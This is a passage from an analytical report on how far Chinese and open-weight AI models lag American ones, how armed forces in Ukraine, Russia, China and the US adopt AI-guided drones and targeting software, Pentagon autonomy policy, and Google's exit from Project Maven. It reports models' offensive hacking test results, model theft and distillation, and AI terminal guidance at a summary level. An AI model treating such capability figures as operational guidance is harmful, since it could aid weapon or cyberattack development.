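Even on an agreed scale, there are two ways to measure the lag. One is to time how long a follower takes to match a particular model. The other, which Epoch uses for its averages for the United States and China, is to measure the lag on each day. Epoch takes the best Chinese score on that day and counts how long ago the best American score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal.

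The two methods can give quite different lags for the same model. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. It appeared more than eight months after GPT-5, which it narrowly beats. But the American frontier stayed close to 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, on 18 November 2025, so by the day-by-day method Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind at release. Both figures measure imitation lags, but for slightly different levels of capability. The longer one is more relevant to a dangerous ability that first appeared in GPT-5.

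By the day-by-day method, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Epoch AI calculates that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. This figure favors open models, because Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the average would have been six months. The open models were also 8 points behind on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At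 that pace, 8 points takes almost seven months. Six or seven months is therefore a better summary of these data than four.

### The American government's tests

CAISI, the US government centre that put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind, runs the models itself and keeps some of its test tasks private. It combines its results into one scale, on which a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model scoring 400 points higher solves about 91 percent of them.

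In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber tasks, such as breaking into software, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released just over four months earlier.

The scores are only weak evidence that the fall from eight months to six reflects rapid catching up. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 are within the margin of error of each other on all seven tests outside cyber that the assessment lists. DeepSeek V4 did slightly better at translating programs from one language to another. Any one of these estimates could realistically be off by a couple of months.

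CAISI has an interest in the outcome. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its duties include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", according to CAISSI's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. But it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results, so it is unlikely to have understated the model's performance by running it badly.

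Headlines about the race changed faster than the models did. In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 did worse in private testing than its maker's own report suggested. In July came Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and the model beat the best from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. Moonshot's own figures were more modest. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that the company published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

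Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never turned one into full control of the program, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. A model can therefore match the frontier in one skill and be far behind in another, and a single figure for a country's lag hides that difference.

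### Why the 2026 estimates disagree

In September the browser maker Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, though Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presents this as a measure of China. Mozilla fitted its estimate to data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The estimate is useful support for Epoch's four months because it rests on a different kind of measurement. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

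Bloomberg Intelligence reports the gap between the best Chinese and American models as a percentage instead of in months. The gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It was about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index had put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, a figure also reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

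A percentage gap between two models' scores can't be converted into time without knowing how fast scores rise. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was about 6 points, or 4 percent, behind the best American model on Epoch's index, but an American model had passed Kimi's level five months earlier. Percentage gaps also shrink when a test becomes too easy, since two models that both score above 95 out of 100 can't be far apart.

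The shortest estimates come from coding. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 exactly two months before, so if Z.ai was right, the lag was two months or less. But on CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which would make the lag more than four months even in coding, Z.ai's strongest area.

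The case for a two-month lag strengthened in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. An outside test of difficult software projects ranked it second, behind Claude Fable 5, which was about two months old. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* cautions that this does not make it as strong in every area. Z.ai also said the model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Companies choose which benchmarks to publicise, so one win is weaker evidence than a CAISI-style average over many tests.

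Some estimates are expert opinions. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind afterwards. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some American experts also put the lead at three years or more in late 2022. Those older estimates were probably too long, given that a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in 14 months, which suggests that even informed people can badly misjudge a rival when they have few results to compare.

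In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, the longest recent figure. The article cites export controls, a Chinese chip industry that is still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is the upper end of a forecast, so it does not contradict an average lag of six or seven months.

| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
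|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, daily average | 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, daily average | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 and American frontier | April 2026 | 8 months | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.2 and American frontier | June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | CAISI |
| Open and closed models, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
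| Chinese and American models, expert opinion | October 2026 | 2–3 months | China Daily |
| Chinese and American models, possible future lag | November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Ahmed |

Tests with published methods support a lag in general ability of roughly four to eight months in the first half of 2026. The lag in coding was probably shorter. Kimi K3 and the models that followed it may have reduced the general lag too, but most of the evidence for that is in percentages and rankings rather than months.

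### How followers catch up

The least expensive way to match frontier capabilities is to learn from published work. Researchers describe techniques in papers, and anyone can study an open-weight model directly. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Chinese companies also learn from each other and could still do so if an American company stopped publishing.

Using a method takes more than reading about it, as the history of GPT-3 shows. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020, but Meta did not release its deliberate copy, OPT-175B, until May 2022. In a 2022 study of how GPT-3 spread, Ben Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for other developers had been access to compute, followed by engineering skill. Both are now far more common, so the two-year gap does not indicate how long the lag is today.

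Staff who change employers take some of that skill with them. Papers rarely mention failed experiments, so people who know which ones failed can save a new employer months of trial and error. A frontier model does not need thousands of specialised engineers, as a stealth fighter does, so a few people can carry a larger share of the necessary knowledge.

Distillation passes on skills that the stronger model displays in its answers, so it may work unevenly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. This may be because American developers' safeguards block requests to write attacks, which leaves few examples to learn from. Distillation also can't start until the follower can query the stronger model, so delaying a release delays distillation by the same amount.

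Theft has no such limit, because a thief who copies a model's parameters from the developer's servers can have the model before release, cutting its imitation lag almost to zero. In July 2026 US officials raised the possibility of sanctions over alleged model theft. That phrase can mean either stealing parameters or distillation, and the two affect the lag very differently because distillation yields only an imperfect copy.

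Smuggled chips and chips rented in foreign data centres give a follower compute, which speeds up its own research as well as its copying. American restraint in building models would not remove this compute, since a follower can use it whether or not there is a new American model to imitate. Chinese chips are a partial substitute. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. But these chips often use incompatible software, and developers lose time adapting their models to each kind.

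Independent research is the hardest channel to observe, because a follower that works something out alone often gets the same result as one that copied. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. The company attributed all the improvement to artificial training environments and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. If that is accurate, Z.ai made a large gain in two months mostly by its own work, although American models may have helped to create the environments.

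Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies that can build competitive models, compared with three American companies at the frontier. With so many followers, one is likely to find a given technique early, which brings forward the date by which China would develop it independently. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Z.ai, is less confident, and told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs of its own and fewer improvements on existing approaches.

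### Training for the test

A developer can raise a benchmark score without making its model much more useful, for example by training on similar problems. If followers do this more than leaders, the measured lag will be too short. Epoch thinks they may, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. CAISI's results for three kinds of task show how much the choice of test can matter.

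| Test | Tasks available to developers? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 is 1 point behind GPT-5.5 in mathematics, 6 points behind in fixing bugs and 36 points behind in translating programs. The translation test is private and the other two are public, so training for the public tests could explain part of this pattern. But the translation test is also the hardest of the three, and hard tests separate strong models better than easy ones, so these scores alone aren't enough to determine how much of the pattern is due to training.

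Cost also matters when a follower wants to use a model widely. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a small American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. An army or company that can afford many copies of a slightly weaker model may get more done than one with a few copies of the best.

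### Models that outsiders never see

Outsiders can usually date a model only by when the company announced it. After OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind finished training a larger model, Gopher, in December 2020 but did not announce it for another year. Measuring by announcements gives a lag of about 18 months, but the actual lag was about seven.

The same problem can make current estimates of the lag too short or too long. If the leading American company finishes a model four months before releasing it, and its Chinese rival releases its own model as soon as it is finished, a measured lag of six months is really ten. Epoch names unreleased American models as a reason its estimates may be too short, and Anthropic held back a strong model when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but many of these companies win customers by publishing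 quickly, so the estimates are more likely to be too short than too long.

### The same lag at a faster pace

The capability gap between leader and follower is the lag multiplied by how fast the frontier advances, so the lag alone is also a poor measure of how much weaker the follower is. Frontier models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, while models without reasoning have gained only 6. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the present pace doubled.

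| Lag | Gap at 6 points a year | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 points | 4.7 points | 9.3 points |
| 7 months | 3.5 points | 8.2 points | 16.3 points |

At the present pace of progress, a follower seven months behind the frontier lacks roughly the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If progress were twice as fast, it would lack twice as much with the same seven-month lag.

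A follower's lag in months can also shrink while its gap in capability stays the same. A follower that stayed 8 points behind would be 16 months behind if the frontier gained 6 points a year, but less than seven months behind if the frontier gained 14. Part of China's apparent catching up since GPT-4 may have happened this way, with American progress speeding up and Chinese progress matching its pace. A month of delay from restraint is therefore worth more when progress is fast, because more capability arrives in that month.

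### From a model score to a military capability

A 2026 CNAS report on Chinese AI, translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), puts China three to 12 months behind the United States. It finds that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that power consumption and slow response times have kept them from wide military use. Benchmark scores don't reflect either problem, because testers run the models in data centres with plenty of electricity and usually don't penalise slow answers.

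Hacking tests come closest to a military task. In one, models had to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded six and seven times. But the network had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also gave the models initial access to the network, which an intelligence service would have to gain itself.

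## Field evidence: how fast armed forces adopt AI and autonomy

Armed forces have been fastest to adopt small AI programs that help a cheap drone hit one target, some of which reached combat within months. They have been slowest to adopt networks that join many sensors, weapons and headquarters, some of which have taken most of a decade. Ukraine, China and the United States provide examples of both with known dates, but armed forces hide much of what they use and manufacturers exaggerate how much their weapons can do alone.

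### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine wanted AI on its small, camera-steered first-person-view (FPV) drones mainly because jamming often cuts the radio link near the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Target recognition is a separate function that finds and labels vehicles or soldiers in the picture.

In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human help, though this was only the company's word. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. That was about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale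 use of AI on short-range FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front, followed in the spring of 2026. By then one Ukrainian manufacturer had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules, and a competitor's modules cost about $50 each.

Mass use therefore came roughly two years after the first reported attacks. Later steps were faster. Ukraine deployed interceptor drones with human pilots in August 2025, and by November some were using AI to finish their attacks on Russia's Shahed-type drones, according to a New York Times report that JL (2026) reposted. JL calls this deployment "at scale", but the report gives only dozens of AI-assisted strikes over about seven months. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025. If it kept up that pace, AI-assisted interceptors stopped well under 1 percent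 of the drones it launched over those seven months.

CSIS's interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers suggest that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful FPV drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Interviewees said that a target that used to take eight or nine drones now takes one or two. Software can now lock on to a target from about a kilometre away in combat, compared with 300 metres in earlier versions, and a new operator can learn to use it in between half an hour and a day.

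These rates probably overstate the gain. Some of the interviewees sell the modules, and nobody has published a controlled comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets. A "success" can also mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Joshi's similar figures came from the same kinds of people. Still, Ukraine has kept buying more of the modules during a war in which it can't afford to waste money, which suggests they help considerably.

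Nearly all of this is partial autonomy. Ukrainian officials often say "autonomous" when they mean "unmanned", and the country has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. It was their first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines by remote control throughout.

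### How soon Russia followed

Russia and Ukraine can each copy the other's drone hardware within weeks, according to CSIS. Software takes longer because Ukrainian companies encrypt it, so capturing a drone doesn't reveal how its guidance works. CSIS does not estimate how much longer encryption makes copying take, and the manufacturers who praise it have an interest in making their products sound hard to copy.

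Russia also had its own programme. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could use AI to search for targets. It contained a Chinese minicomputer with a processor from the American company Nvidia. Russia was fielding AI-guided drones in the same year that Ukraine began using them on a large scale, so the lag was probably less than a year and may have been close to zero. Both countries could buy small processors and download open-source image-recognition software. If Ukraine had held back, it would probably have delayed Russia very little and lost many more drones to jamming.

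It is less clear how much the V2U does alone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written in mid-2026, calls it "fully autonomous" but also states that no country has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, in which a drone plans its route, finds a target and decides how to strike it. These statements conflict unless the paper uses "autonomous" in two senses. Ukraine's intelligence service also has reason to stress the danger of Russian weapons.

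Russia has taken much longer to match Ukraine's command software, Delta. Volunteers began Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians, and helps units track each other's drones. Russian military theorists have repeatedly called Delta a Ukrainian advantage. But in mid-2026 Russia was still building its equivalent, Svod. Many of its drone units did already use Glaz/Groza, a simpler system that civilians had developed.

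Measuring Russia's lag from Delta's start ten years ago overstates it, because Delta was little more than a map at first. Measured from the full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia was still four years behind, despite knowing what Delta could do. Engineers can learn to build a drone by studying a captured one, but software like Delta is only useful if thousands of soldiers enter information and trust what others have entered.

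### China: quick experiments, uncertain use

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so evidence about its armed forces comes mostly from research papers, purchasing records and exhibitions. These show what laboratories have tried and what units want to buy, but seldom what soldiers use.

The best-known example is ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the armed forces' main research institute. In November 2024, Reuters reported that they had built it from Llama 2, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2023, and adapted it with about 100,000 military dialogue records. The work took at most 11 months, the time between the model's release and the paper. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this. The researchers reported good results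 without explaining how they had measured them, and did not say whether any unit had put the model into service.

Withholding Llama 2 would probably have delayed the researchers by only a few months. Alibaba released Qwen-14B, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size, in September 2023, two months after Llama 2. But Qwen's developers had based much of their design on the first Llama, so Meta might have caused a longer delay if it had never published any of its models.

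By 2025 Chinese military organisations were mainly looking to DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Reuters found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the state arms manufacturer Norinco showed a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. Norinco had presumably added the model to an existing vehicle, since a month is too short to design a new one. In March a military hospital announced that it was using R1. Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products described in the records.

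Chinese military demand for AI is clearly broad. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. But a contract award is only the start of fielding, and some of these products may never have worked. Public notices would also omit secret purchases, which are probably the most important.

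*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed dozens of journal articles by Chinese defence experts and found complaints about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and systems that commanders might not trust. Most of the articles predate ChatGPT, and researchers who want more funding have reason to emphasise problems. The complaints are still informative because few of them concern the quality of the best available model. If data and networks are still the main obstacles, getting a better American or Chinese model six months later might not delay China's forces at all.

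### The United States: fast with models, slow with drones

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the American military "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as the Kroc Institute quotes it. He wanted the forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That would be very fast by military standards, but the target covers only access to a model, which is an early step towards using it well.

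The Pentagon had not reached that goal by the summer. On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 120 days to speed up purchasing and close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff could use.

American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Anthropic and the software company Palantir had announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. Heavy use in combat followed within 16 months. The figure doesn't show how much Claude contributed to each attack, which could have ranged from summarising a report to suggesting a target.

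Early in the war, the United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had listed as a military site, reportedly because its data were out of date. A newer model would not necessarily have prevented this, since the error was in the data rather than the reasoning. An army can field AI quickly by connecting it to old records and giving staff little time to check them, but it will then make more mistakes.

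The American military's own AI projects have taken longer. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone footage and had a first version in use against Islamic State by December. But the deputy defence secretary did not make its successor, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme with a secure place in the budget until March 2026. Maven's fielding lag was therefore eight months measured to first use, or almost nine years measured to formal adoption.

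The Pentagon's effort to field cheap drones has been a clearer disappointment. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, which was meant to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years. When the deadline passed in August 2025, the press reported deliveries in the hundreds. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator late that year with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much. Another programme, Drone Dominance, aims to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones over about two years, and it is too early to judge it against its final target.

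The Pentagon has also kept changing who is in charge of its drone programmes. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the scattered programmes together. It is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, and the officials setting it up planned to nominate a commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires legislation, though the officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. These changes may eventually speed up fielding, but each one takes time away from that work.

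### Why some systems take years

As with carriers, the lag depends partly on the end point chosen, because a research paper or public display comes much earlier than regular use in combat.

| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptors with human pilots, August 2025 | First AI-assisted interceptions, November 2025 | 3 months |
| Project Maven begins, April 2017 | First use against Islamic State, December 2017 | 8 months |
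| Meta releases Llama 2, July 2023 | Chinese paper on ChatBIT, June 2024 | 11 months |
| Claude offered to US defence agencies, November 2024 | Heavy use in the Iran war, from late February 2026 | Under 16 months |
| First reported AI attacks in Ukraine, October 2023 | Large-scale use on FPV drones, 2025 | About 2 years |
| Project Maven begins, April 2017 | Its successor becomes a formal programme, March 2026 | Almost 9 years |

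An armed force can add software to systems it already uses within a year or two. Ukrainian crews already had drones, targets and pilots when guidance modules arrived, and American analysts already had computers and classified networks. Replicator, by contrast, needed new factories, contracts and operators as well as software. These few well-documented cases probably leave out failures, which armies rarely publicise, so typical lags may be longer.

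The orders in Trump's June memorandum show which obstacles American officials considered most serious. Agencies had to set up shared stores of data and models, produce standard methods for testing AI, train staff and plan for more computing power on secure networks. Most tasks had deadlines of 90 or 120 days. Agencies could meet such a deadline by finishing a plan or a training course long before it changed how units work.

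Connecting systems may take longest. CSIS blames American delays on ambitious top-down designs and the effort of linking old equipment. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines are each building their own version of a common network, and drone manufacturers make integration harder by selling control software that works best with their own products. In May 2026 the Army brought contractors to Fort Carson, Colorado, to make their systems exchange data. Ukraine had less old equipment to connect, and built Delta around drones and modern sensors first.

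CSIS concludes that the first country to build such a network for autonomous warfare will gain an advantage comparable to that of the first nuclear power, which it says lasted a generation. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, which weakens the comparison. But Russia's slow progress with Svod suggests that a lead in networks lasts longer than a lead in drones.

Purchasing rules add to the wait even for urgently needed equipment. In November 2026, more than four years after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Hegseth was still trying to shorten the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

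Soldiers also have to trust a system before they rely on it. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew FPV drones in Ukraine from late 2024 to early 2025, wrote that he ended his tour "a bit disillusioned" because the drones were easy to jam. He left just before AI guidance became common. Units that had similar experiences may need to see AI-guided drones work before they change their tactics.

War shortens many of these steps. Soldiers in Ukraine can report a fault to a manufacturer and soon test the corrected version in combat. The number of Ukrainian drone companies grew from seven in 2022 to about 500 by 2026, according to Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race*. The pressure of war also gives commanders a reason to accept systems that would fail a peacetime test, but it doesn't remove every obstacle, as Svod shows.

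Commercial parts help because manufacturers can start with existing chips and software. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images. These models run on cheap processors and can be updated quickly when Russia changes its camouflage. The companies have done this even though China banned sales of key drone components to Ukraine. That ban, an example of export restraint during a war, encouraged Ukraine to develop its own supplies.

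Allies can shorten each other's lag by sharing what they have learned. Ukraine is willing to give Britain its battlefield data, which would let British developers train models on images of real combat that they could not easily collect themselves. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, already works with NATO data links and Polish artillery software, and the American manufacturer Skydio has connected its drones to Delta. A state that decides not to develop such systems can't prevent others from sharing in this way.

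### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American limit on autonomous weapons is an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

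A weapon that selects its own targets normally needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Its developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from that review, including human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

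Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review, and most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones would qualify because a pilot chooses the target. American forces could therefore have bought similar drones without the review. They were slow to adopt even FPV drones that a pilot steers all the way, which don't need it either. The directive therefore can't be the main reason for either delay.

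Public descriptions often make the directive sound stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The text is closer to how Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, described it when the current version came out. Breaking Defense reported him as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

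Nobody outside the government can tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its review of lethal autonomous weapons. Officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The review may have stopped several weapons or none. It could also have discouraged developers from proposing weapons they expected officials to reject, which a list of reviews would not show.

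Trump's June memorandum required an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and yearly reviews after that. By late September the government had not published a new version, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that drew on the Washington Post (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). CSIS wants the new version to cover drones and missiles and also software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The policy would then apply to future battle-management systems that could choose and attack targets without an operator.

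A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer. The rules, part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, would turn some of the directive's testing requirements into law and make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress. They would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks, but like the directive, they do not define those levels. A law would be harder to reverse than an internal policy, so rivals would have somewhat more reason to believe the limit would last.

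American diplomats have worked against some similar limits abroad. In September they and their Russian counterparts removed several safeguards from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, including requirements that the weapons behave predictably and that people review the targets AI systems choose, according to 谭. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the UN talks will continue until 2028. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing that a global convention was unrealistic for now. He suggested that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define (Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

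### Have national limits delayed anyone else?

There is no good evidence that one state's limits on autonomous weapons have delayed another state's development of them. Russia developed the V2U while US Directive 3000.09 was in force, using foreign commercial parts and responding to Ukrainian jamming. It didn't need an American autonomous weapon to copy. In the earlier model, Russia's independent date came before it could have imitated the United States, so American restraint caused no delay.

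China also stated a limit in 2018, when it told the UN talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that are impossible to switch off and can evolve on their own, so few real systems would qualify. Neither the United States nor Russia had reason to give up anything in response.

Ukraine's forces still leave the decision to attack to people, but they have practical reasons for doing so. AI still performs poorly in bad weather and against camouflaged or fast-moving targets, and a drone that hits the wrong target may kill Ukrainian soldiers. Western governments that supply Ukraine may also have encouraged caution, but there is no evidence that the American directive changed what Ukraine fielded.

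American restraint would be more likely to delay other states if the United States led in the weapon it was limiting. Ukraine and Russia lead in small AI-guided drones, and American restraint would do little to slow followers because they can study the war. Restraint could matter more for aircraft or undersea weapons that require expensive engineering, where other states have fewer examples to copy. Secrecy around those programmes makes any delay very hard to detect.

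CSIS argues that waiting puts the United States at a disadvantage, because Russia learns from every autonomous attack it makes. It recommends that American forces experiment on their own training ranges, which would let them prepare without using the weapons in war. A state that does this loses less time if it decides not to field a weapon and later changes its mind. But rivals might see the experiments as preparation for a sudden reversal, which would give them less reason to hold back themselves.

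## Case reports: AI developers that withheld models or refused military uses

AI companies have sometimes unilaterally refused a military customer or kept a model from the public. Their decisions are easier to date than most national ones, because contracts, court papers and product launches leave a record.

A company's restraint can delay the customer who wanted the product, delay rivals who would have copied or queried it, and change the norms or contract terms that other suppliers work under. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a refusal might delay the Pentagon by six months without delaying China at all, because Chinese developers lose nothing when an American company turns down the American military.

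### Google leaves Project Maven

Google's part in the Pentagon's Project Maven became public in March 2018, and several thousand employees signed a letter of protest. In early June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Executives had said the work was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using the same algorithms, which another company maintained until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

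By then the Pentagon had several other suppliers. Microsoft had helped since Maven's early days, and in 2018 Palantir began working on a platform to display the project's results. The defence start-up Anduril had joined by March 2019, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). DatacenterDynamics reports that Microsoft took on about $30 million of related work in 2019 and Amazon about $20 million in 2020.

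Nobody outside the programme has published a comparison of these suppliers' software with Google's. Google's contribution is also hard to judge because more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Use of the system grew to over 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protests. Palantir's platform later became the Maven Smart System, which helped American officers pass on 267 possible targets on one day in the war in Ukraine.

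One member of the Maven team has claimed that Google's resistance caused a harmful delay. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, he wrote that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. He had a stake in the project and gave no estimate of the delay, and the strike came about two years after Google's contract ended. The contracts that went to Microsoft and Amazon were far smaller than the $250 million a year Google had hoped for, so the work may have shrunk. But Maven's budget is secret, and the money may have gone elsewhere. A delay of more than a year seems unlikely, because Google's algorithms were still running and other companies were already at work.

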